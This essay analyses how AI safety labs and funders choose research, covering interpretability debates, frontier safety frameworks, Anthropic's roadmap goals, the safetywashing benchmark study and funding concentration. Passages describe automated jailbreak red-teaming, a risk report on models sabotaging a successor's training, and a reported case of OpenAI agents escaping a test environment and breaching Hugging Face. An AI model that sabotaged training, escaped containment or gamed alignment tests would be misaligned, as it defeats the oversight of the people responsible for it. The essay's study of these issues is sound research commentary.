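Tools that a team has already built make its next project resemble its last. Suppose a team spends a year writing software that reads a model's internal activity. At the next budget round, it could propose using the software to look for deception, which would take a month, or a project to stop thieves from copying the model, which would need new staff and a year of preparation. The team proposes the work on deception. The application form asks which risk the project addresses, and the team truthfully answers "deception". Someone reading the form would think the team started with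 the risk and then designed the project, when it chose the project because it already had the software.

Job advertisements can also start from a method. In *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring*, Google DeepMind recruited people for "applied interpretability", so it had chosen the method before it knew who would do the work. The team said one attraction was that trying techniques on real problems shows which interpretability tools are useful, so it was choosing problems partly to test its tools. That is a reasonable way to improve a tool, but most agendas are presented in the opposite order, with the problem first and the method second.

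Publication norms can also keep a method in use. Charbel-Raphaël complained that people judged interpretability papers by a more lenient standard than other safety research. Other researchers had recently found effective attacks on leading chatbots without studying the models' internals, and he thought the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found them. When a field judges work mainly against its own earlier results, a team can publish steady improvements without showing that they reduce any risk.

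Researchers' tastes may also affect what they work on. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) revive an old distinction in AI between "neats", who want clean and complete explanations, and "scruffies", who are content with whatever works. They think mechanistic interpretability attracts neats. This is plausible, but they offer no data on researchers' tastes, and researchers might also want complete explanations because they believe safety requires them.

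The last step in the mechanism is to fit a risk to the work. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an early account of the field, says that Olah mainly works on interpretability, then lists four ways such work might help with safety, beginning with checking a model for problems before release. However, the interviewer chose to start with the work, and Olah had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he had thought about risks before.

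Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, wrote in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post that he does not usually try too hard to work backwards from theories of change to today's research. He sees interpretability mainly as a bet on creating "affordances", new things researchers can do with a model, which may later improve other alignment techniques. On that account, researchers have real reasons for the work, but those reasons have little effect on which project they choose next.

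### Twenty reasons for one method

Charbel-Raphaël's post began as a reply to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. He rejected nearly all of them and raised three general objections. He argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. He also thought researchers expected it to serve too many goals at once, and would do better to pursue each one directly. His third objection was that the resulting knowledge might help companies build more powerful AI.

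Charbel-Raphaël then went through the list item by item. To the claim that interpretability could help predict what future systems will do, he replied that researchers had usually discovered surprising abilities by testing a model's behaviour, and had looked inside to explain them only afterwards. On detecting deception, he cited a scale by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, on which only the highest two of eight levels of interpretability would help, and put the field at level two.

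Another proposal was to list every feature that a model represents and look for dangerous ones. He objected that a feature responding to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is just good at recognising guns. The best reason he could find for interpretability was that it attracts new people to AI safety. He recommended starting from scenarios of harm instead, and preferred work such as tests for dangerous capabilities and technical support for regulation.

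In a later review of the post, he withdrew some of this. He had been surprised by the success of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. He now considered his claim that detecting deception was out of reach "a little bit too strong". He thought he had probably worried too much about helping companies build more powerful systems, and that he should have put more value on understanding models. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he still thought too many junior researchers had chosen the field.

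The 20 reasons don't prove loose coupling. People who have a method and need a justification will keep producing justifications, and may not mind much which one succeeds, but a general-purpose tool also has many uses. Doctors use microscopes to study many diseases, and nobody concludes that they chose the microscope first and looked for a justification afterwards. The length of the list is especially weak evidence because the list collected possible reasons, and Charbel-Raphaël conceded that some of the ideas he attacked had no actual supporters.

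Reasons shape the work if different reasons lead to different projects, as they do in an example from Shah. If a tool could find which facts a model's answer depends on, one team might use it to build situations that make the model fail, while another might use it to investigate why a model had already misbehaved. These projects need different data and different measures of success. But if a team changed its stated reason from deception to misuse and kept running the same experiments, its reasons would seem only loosely connected to its work. Charbel-Raphaël showed that many of the reasons were weak when he wrote, but he didn't show that researchers had swapped one reason for another while doing the same work.

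His change of mind also complicates his advice to start from the harm. He revised his view because of new techniques, not because anyone had sent him a better theory of change, and he had not foreseen some of their uses.

### Investment without returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a different complaint, that money and talent kept flowing into mechanistic interpretability after its results had disappointed. Part of their case is theoretical. An advanced model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can condense it into an explanation a person can follow without losing the rare cases in which safety failures often occur.

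Hendrycks and Hiscott also review five lines of work, from pictures of what individual neurons respond to, introduced in 2015, to sparse autoencoders. They write that each caused excitement and ran into serious problems. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision, but its output barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that support should depend on this record, not mainly on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

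If they are right, the field kept pursuing a method without evidence that it was useful, as the method-led view predicts. However, they give no figures for spending over time and don't compare the method's returns with those of other safety research. They also report that Google DeepMind cut back some of this work in March 2025 after poor results, so at least one organisation responded to the evidence. And because they blame leaders and grantmakers, their account partly supports the interest-led view instead.

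Others judge the same record more favourably. Hendrycks and Hiscott were answering an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical benefits, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language models. Most of these benefits made AI work better, but showing that they also made it safer would take a further argument. Someone who counts all useful discoveries as returns on the research can therefore accept the same results as Hendrycks and Hiscott and still disagree with them.

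As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers study and alter patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so one of the best-known critics of method-led research is also recommending the method he knows best, though that is no argument against the method.

### Specialists who stick to what they do best

Nearly everything above could also happen in an organisation that cared only about reducing risk, because people do better work in their own speciality. Suppose that preventing the theft of models matters twice as much as detecting deception, but an interpretability team makes five times as much progress on deception as on theft. The team should work on deception and leave theft to a security team. An outsider would see it keep using its favourite tools and naming whichever risk those tools suit, which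 is also what the method-led view predicts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends its choices in these terms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it gives up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and says it will choose important problems according to its comparative advantage. It lists its members' strengths, such as altering a model's internal activity and investigating odd behaviour in depth. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, and using specialised tools only when those fail. A team that only wanted to keep using its specialised tools would have little reason to adopt this rule, because simpler methods will sometimes be enough.

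Even so, the post is about how interpretability researchers can have the most impact, which takes the researchers as given. The team says it thinks about strategy occasionally and otherwise looks for projects within areas that suit its strengths. It may therefore let risk guide its strategy reviews but choose most projects in between based on its skills.

This defence works better for a team than for the field. A team with rare skills may be right to use them, but somebody still has to decide how many such teams there should be. Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with most of Charbel-Raphaël's post, accepted on the basis of his figures that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Comparative advantage also depends on past training. If students in 2023 learned interpretability because the available courses and mentors taught it, it may now be what they do best, and a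 rational choice of project today would still reflect what was on offer when they trained.

People can also change their speciality. Charbel-Raphaël once asked how to reuse his mathematics, but he later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, and he is confident that his new work reduces risk more than his old work did.

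## The view that risks come first

Charbel-Raphaël advised safety researchers to start from scenarios of harm, and on paper the largest AI companies already do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk, lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety framework. Such a framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company would then need. If companies follow these frameworks, their safety work is risk-led.

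The best argument for this view is that the frameworks lead to work that nobody would choose just to use their favourite method. Anthropic's current goals include keeping central records of all its critical AI development and improving the physical security of its data centres. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that such work needs cooperation, and sometimes sacrifices, from several departments and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. A company that chose work to suit its researchers' skills would probably do less of it. But security engineers have favourite methods too, so the argument is suggestive at best.

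### From a threat to a research goal

The procedure starts with a threat model, then sets a capability threshold, a safeguard and finally a research goal. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers four threats. One is that AI could speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself so much that it threatens international security.

A capability threshold is the point at which a threat calls for stronger protection. Anthropic will consider this one crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If more computing power and better algorithms normally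 make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, not 18.

At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This requires safeguards that are very hard to get around. Anthropic therefore set a goal of getting better at red-teaming, which means trying to break its own safeguards.

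OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar procedures. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff report on what a new model can do and how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remained the foundation of its approach, alongside a new one written to meet legal requirements.

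Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The company says it also applies protections before a model reaches a critical level.

These procedures mainly govern testing and release. A company can follow them and still choose most of its research in some other way. Anthropic is a more informative case because it also publishes research and security goals with deadlines.

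### One goal from start to finish

Anthropic publishes these goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its *Previous goals* (2026) is a public archive of the old wording of completed and altered goals, with dates and reasons for each change. Without the archive, the company could remove a goal it had missed or rewrite it to match what it had done, and few outsiders would notice.

On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its existing bug bounty combined. Jailbreaks are ways to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the bounty pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic wanted the new method because it expected to face more sophisticated attackers than the bounty could imitate. The goal concerned classifiers, programs that screen conversations, in this case for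 help with chemical and biological weapons.

The deadline fits the risk-led view. Anthropic (2026) writes in the Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The date therefore seems to come from a forecast of the danger rather than a budget round or a product launch.

Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with human bounty hunters on every pairing of 8 questions with 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

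The goal's original wording is still public, so anyone can compare it with this result. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. The goal also concerned the participants' collective ability, while Anthropic compared its system with the single best submission for each pair. That standard is demanding because hundreds of people took part in the bounty programme. However, a system could find the best jailbreak every time and still miss some types that the crowd found. Anthropic also judged its own success, and in October it was still promising a more detailed account.

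The archive contains less evidence about why Anthropic chose this goal. When it set the goal, it already had "a technical path in mind", and its bug bounty provided an existing standard of comparison. A method-led company might have chosen the same goal for those reasons. But Anthropic wants its goals to be achievable, so it would have needed some idea of how to reach this one even if it had chosen it purely because of the risk.

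### Goals that Anthropic moved or dropped

By late October 2026 the archive contained five former goals, all dating from February.

| Goal | First target date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bug bounty with internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed it on 6 October 2026 |
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Chose two by 2 April, then postponed part of one from May to September |
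| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished the study on 29 March, then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Counted the goal as met by 8 July |
| Check that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired it on 19 October, partly met |

The postponed project was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, including isolated computer networks. In May, ten days before the first part was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months to put the resources into broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. A company that puts risks first should move resources when its estimates change, but a company that had fallen behind could give the same explanation. Anthropic published no figures for the safety benefit of either the project or the broader improvements.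 When it declared the project broadly complete in October, it added that it had not concentrated on the physical security controls in the original plan.

The other project began as "provable inference", a technique for showing that an output came from a particular version of a model. The technique would protect against attackers who secretly alter a model after training. By October Anthropic had built a working prototype but dropped the name, because it suggested a narrower approach than the company thought necessary. Anthropic now defines the project by its aim of being confident that nobody has tampered with the outputs, and accepts several ways of achieving it. A team attached to its method would be more likely to keep the method and look for another aim.

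The data-retention goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had promised either to set a new goal or to announce that it would not, so setting none did not break its promise. Instead, it started a major project on data retention and said its internal processes would create enough pressure to finish it. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check the progress of a project with no public deadline.

The retired goal fits the risk-led view least well. It included regular checks of training data against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public account of how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic ran one check, concluded that it found nothing existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of the data also found nothing. This seems a sensible reason to stop, although the check was designed to find only glaring conflicts that Claude itself could detect.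 Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" that August. Two months later, Anthropic retired the only alignment goal in the Roadmap without setting another, apart from a plan to keep the public constitution up to date. If risk assessments drove the goals, one would expect Anthropic to keep or add alignment goals after raising its rating.

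Work can continue after a lab retires a goal. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment, and all its recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) include evidence from interpretability. It says it needs time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. The company can name the risk but does not know which work would reduce it, which is what Cohen and colleagues meant by unclear technology.

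### How funders score work

Philanthropic funders rarely have capability thresholds to work from. Many of them, including Coefficient Giving, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little work others are doing on a problem. A common version multiplies three ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

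The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate quantities cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that preventing the theft of models is twice as important as detecting deception and equally tractable, but already receives $100 million a year while detecting deception receives $10 million. An extra $1 million would increase spending on preventing theft by 1% or spending on detecting deception by 10%. It would therefore do five times as much good if spent on detecting deception.

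A risk-led funder may therefore be right to give its next grant to the smaller risk, which makes such funders harder to recognise from their grants alone. Neglectedness also partly corrects tractability's bias towards existing methods, because a popular method applied to a crowded problem scores lower. The expert survey of research areas left out neglectedness, so its ranking lacked this correction.

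Risk can play a smaller role in the criteria for a particular funding call. Of UK AISI's five criteria for the Alignment Project, only relevance clearly concerned the problem itself, while feasibility and team capability concerned whether the applicants could do the work. The institute had mostly considered risk earlier, when it wrote its agenda.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did something similar in February 2025, when it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It divided the call into 21 research areas in five groups. The group on sophisticated misbehaviour was based on dangers, such as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The largest group, model transparency, was based on methods, including several kinds of interpretability. Another group covered adversarial machine learning, which combines attacks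 on models with tests of safeguards.

Methods therefore shaped the call more than risks did. But nearly all of it addressed one broad concern, that increasingly capable models might not be trustworthy or aligned, which the funder had chosen before listing any methods. Researchers can also recognise their own skills in a list of methods more easily than they can work out which of those skills a risk requires. The call is consistent with a funder choosing the risk first and then letting the available methods shape much of the rest.

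### Thresholds and the tests that already exist

Critics can object that a company might write its framework around tests it already has. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research. One reason is that AI research is "more tractable to assess". Another is the risk that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers.

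OpenAI builds the same preference into its rules. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the 2025 revision. Manipulation through millions of conversations would be gradual and hard to measure, so it might fail these criteria however much harm it did. OpenAI has a separate list of less well understood risks for further research, which partly answers this objection.

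Anthropic's record is a better answer, because the company has kept thresholds even when its tests could not show whether a model had crossed them. In 2024 it replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, partly because fixed tests might miss new risks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out its threshold for AI research had come to depend on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the definition had proved difficult to turn into a workable test. By August its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. A company that wrote thresholds to suit its tests would presumably have chosen something easier to measure.

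But a threshold cannot reliably trigger anything if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found that the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

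Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

Schedules can also displace judgements about risk. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. For a time, this schedule determined part of the teams' work, much as Cohen and colleagues would expect. The company later found that the schedule had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods, and it extended the interval to six months.

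The link between thresholds and safeguards has also weakened. Anthropic once committed to putting the required protections in place whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, its most demanding safeguards have been recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections, and that the Roadmap's goals are not binding. A risk assessment can therefore still determine what Anthropic recommends for the industry, but competition affects what the company promises to do itself.

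### Why the risk was low

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misaligned models. The threat is that a model with access to important systems could sabotage them, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the argument on eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Most of the others concern alignment and measures to limit harm, and one is that the company has considered enough possible threats.

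In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

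On this reading, Anthropic's safety work deserves little of the credit for the low risk, but that does not show that the company chose the work for the wrong reasons. Safeguards may be intended for more capable models, and Anthropic's policy allows the argument for safety to depend heavily on the models' limited capabilities at first. That argument will weaken as the models improve, but a risk-led company would need something else ready by then.

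A more damaging finding is that METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. An assessment can guide the choice of work only if it would change when the danger changed. Anthropic's assessments do sometimes change. In August it raised its ratings for two of the four threats, including the risk that models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It raised that rating after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

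## The view that money, mandates and imitation decide

Competition already limits what Anthropic promises to do about the risks it names. On the interest-led view, commercial pressure also helps determine which safety work organisations choose, as do the wishes of funders and the example of other organisations. A researcher may still sincerely believe in a project that kept its funding because it also helped the product or resembled what everyone else was doing.

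Over many decisions, this view predicts a steady bias in one direction, which changes only when the money, the government's mandate or the fashion does, whereas the garbage can model predicts choices that vary with timing. When the invented institute gave its chemistry team the work on hacking, the outcome depended on whether the budget meeting fell in March or April. If interests decide, the month should hardly matter, because the institute would fund whatever its minister most wanted to announce.

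### Safety work that also improves the product

An AI company has a commercial reason to favour safety work that makes its models more useful. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not intend, and also easier to sell. That may help explain why the *Shallow review* found so many people working on such training. But customers would not notice if a company tested whether its model would sabotage the training of a successor.

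Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this complaint in *Safetywashing*. It holds that researchers have reduced human values to people's preferences, and then to business users' preferences about tasks such as code completion and copy editing, so that "alignment" amounts to "business alignment". They list this among the "dubious intuitive arguments" about alignment research, because they think only measurement can settle such disputes.

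Commercial pressure is also uneven. *From the Ivy Tower to the C-suite* (2012) argues that garbage can processes may affect corporate strategy too, since a company can aim to maximise profit without knowing how to do so years ahead. The bias should therefore be strongest for work that pays off soon, such as reducing wrong answers in the next release, and weaker for research that might become useful in five years.

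### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

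They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

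The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI that surpasses its supervisors | 0.89 |
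| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

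Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined closely tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

Their example, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), shows how easily this can happen. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term for poor calibration to a term that shrinks as accuracy improves. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a better score of 0.10. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while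 a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

These results show that companies could pass off commercial work as safety work, but not how often they do. Ren and colleagues proposed three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers word grant applications to suit funders. They analysed benchmark scores, not budgets, so they could not test how much any of these causes affects the choice of projects. The correlations might have an innocent explanation, since companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe.

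Later research has found that the relationship depends heavily on the measure used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The latter correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so conclusions from small groups of models can be badly wrong.

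R-Judge's headline score can also reward a program that exercises no judgement. One that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored better than five of the 21 models with valid results. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which covers eight models that operate phones, reports that general capability correlated at 0.91 with one of the paper's measures but only 0.24 with its measure of conditional safety.

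Researchers have also built tests on which scores don't automatically rise as models become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it states what it believes). Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Now that such tests exist, outsiders have more reason than they did in 2024 to be suspicious of a company that reports only the measures that improve with scale.

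### A few large funders

Nonprofits have no product to sell, but many depend on a single funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), the philanthropic adviser Jack Lewars writes that Coefficient Giving gives substantially more to AI safety than any other funder, and at least ten times as much as almost all of them.

According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, with about 86% going to AI. That November, Coefficient Giving awarded more than that, $36.6 million, to a single organisation, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, most of it from the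 Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

These figures cannot be expressed as a share of all safety funding, because nobody appears to have published a reliable total that includes the companies' own teams. Philanthropy is also becoming less concentrated in one respect, since the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, although its causes include disease prevention.

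Lewars compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks the number of funders matters less than whether another could step in if a grantee's main funder left, and that often none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" His evidence is anecdotal and not limited to AI safety. He runs an advisory firm and manages a fund, and acknowledges that this gives him a conflict of interest.

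Dependence makes grantees adopt their funder's priorities, but it does not determine what those priorities are. If Coefficient Giving assesses risks well, even a nonprofit that only wants to please it will do work that reduces risk, but if it overlooks something, many grantees will too. For example, applicants to its 2025 call for proposals had a reason to describe their work as one of the 21 listed research areas. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, which extends its influence beyond its own grants.

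Lewars would like to see several large funders who can correct one another. He admits that with more funders able to act alone, one is more likely to back a harmful project that the rest have rejected. New foundations might also hire from the same small group of people and reach the same conclusions.

The next large source of money could create a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock-market listings. Organisations that examine these companies could then depend on the companies' share prices. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises.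 TNW points out that a fall in AI shares could shrink the budget for such scrutiny just as the case for it grew stronger. Berger argues that philanthropy should have a role because governments move more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. If the interest-led view is right, grantees will gradually avoid work that threatens their donors' wealth, but the Redwood case is not evidence that they have.

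### Copying when nobody can measure success

Organisations can also become alike without sharing a funder. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, called this process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that control resources. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when it is unclear what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar methods and carry them from job to job. Powell had seen such conformity among students who, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, would dash into the bathrooms in colourful clothes before job interviews and come out in muted business attire.

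DiMaggio and Powell linked this growing similarity to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, which are also two of the conditions for an organized anarchy. Cohen and colleagues expected these conditions to make an organisation's choices depend on who and what happened to be available, whereas DiMaggio and Powell expected them to make organisations copy their peers. A new safety institute that cannot tell which tests reduce risk can still see which tests the established institutes run, and few people will blame it for running the same ones.

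The twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks may be an example of imitation, because their documents have much in common. But they might also have responded separately to the same dangers or laws. *The Typical Tools for the Job* (Schneiberg and Clemens, 2006) describes how sociologists have tried to separate outside influence from local need. Studies of schooling, for instance, found that education policies were unexpectedly similar across countries and had little or no connection with what each economy needed. A similar study could check whether AI companies adopt the same biological tests even when their models differ greatly in biological ability.

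Even a positive result would not show which kind of outside influence mattered. Schneiberg and Clemens warn that researchers too often treat evidence of outside influence as proof of a cultural cause such as imitation. A company might run a test because a rival does, because a regulator expects it, or because its new head of safety ran the same test in a previous job.

### The lid on the garbage can

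Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass combined the two theories in *The Lid on the Garbage Can* (1989), a study of college textbook publishers. They found that institutional pressure narrowed the outcomes of a disorderly process, so an organisation can make decisions chaotically and still produce predictable results.

Later research on the same industry shows how narrow textbooks' coverage can become. Manza, Sauder and Wright (2010), in *Producing Textbook Sociology*, examined the section headings in all 38 introductory sociology textbooks they found on the American market in 1999. In their sections on theory, 35 had a heading for structural functionalism, 34 for conflict theory and 30 for symbolic interactionism. The next most common theory, feminism, had a heading in only three. By most accounts, researchers had stopped seeing their discipline in terms of the top three theories decades earlier.

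The uniformity started abruptly. A review of textbooks from 1958 to 1977 found no sign of it. One successful textbook introduced the three-part scheme in 1975, and a best-seller adopted it in 1977. All 19 textbooks in a review covering 1978 to 1980 then used it. Manza and colleagues interviewed textbook writers and editors to find out why the scheme had lasted. Publishers could lose a lot of money on an unusual book, so they surveyed lecturers to find out what lecturers wanted. Many lecturers had heavy teaching loads and little reason to rewrite their courses. Most textbook writers also came from teaching colleges, where fewer people did serious research.

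This history suggests that timing and institutional pressure can matter at different stages. If a different book had become the best-seller in 1977, students might have spent the next 30 years learning different theories. Similarly, a method in AI safety might become prominent because a few people with the right skills were available at the right moment, then stay prominent because funders and employers came to expect it. A stable pattern today would therefore not prove that interests created it.

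It also matters whether one studies a single organisation or the whole field. In the passage Healy quotes, the sociologist John Meyer adds that decoupling in individual cases is compatible with a good deal of coherence across the system. An observer at one institute's budget meetings might therefore see a garbage can even when a comparison of twenty institutes' agendas shows conformity.

Textbook publishers could see which books sold and copy those, but safety organisations have no equivalent measure of success, so they are more likely to copy whatever attracts grants, staff and attention. That could make a poor choice even harder to reverse, because they would have no equivalent of falling sales to alert them to the mistake.

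### When useful work also reduces risk

Defenders of the companies can reply that commercial value is not evidence of a bad choice. A model that misunderstands instructions is a poor product, and a dangerous one if it controls important systems. Work that pays for itself can also leave more money for other safety projects.

How much such work reduces risk depends partly on when companies release their models. If a company releases a model as soon as the model makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 tasks, reliability research would bring the release forward but leave the released model's error rate about the same. If customers reward reliability beyond that threshold, the company may use some of the gain to offer a more reliable model. Greater capability can also increase other risks. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, the capability that lets a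 model teach chemistry also helps people who want to cause harm.

Separating the two motives requires cases in which they would lead to different choices. Suppose a company can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. It estimates beforehand that the first would reduce risk by five units and do nothing for sales, while the second would reduce risk by two units and attract customers. If the company repeatedly chose projects like the second, commercial value would better explain its choices, unless it spent the extra revenue on safety work that reduced risk by more than the three units it gave up. Counting a company's safety papers cannot separate the motives, because the count leaves out the projects it rejected.

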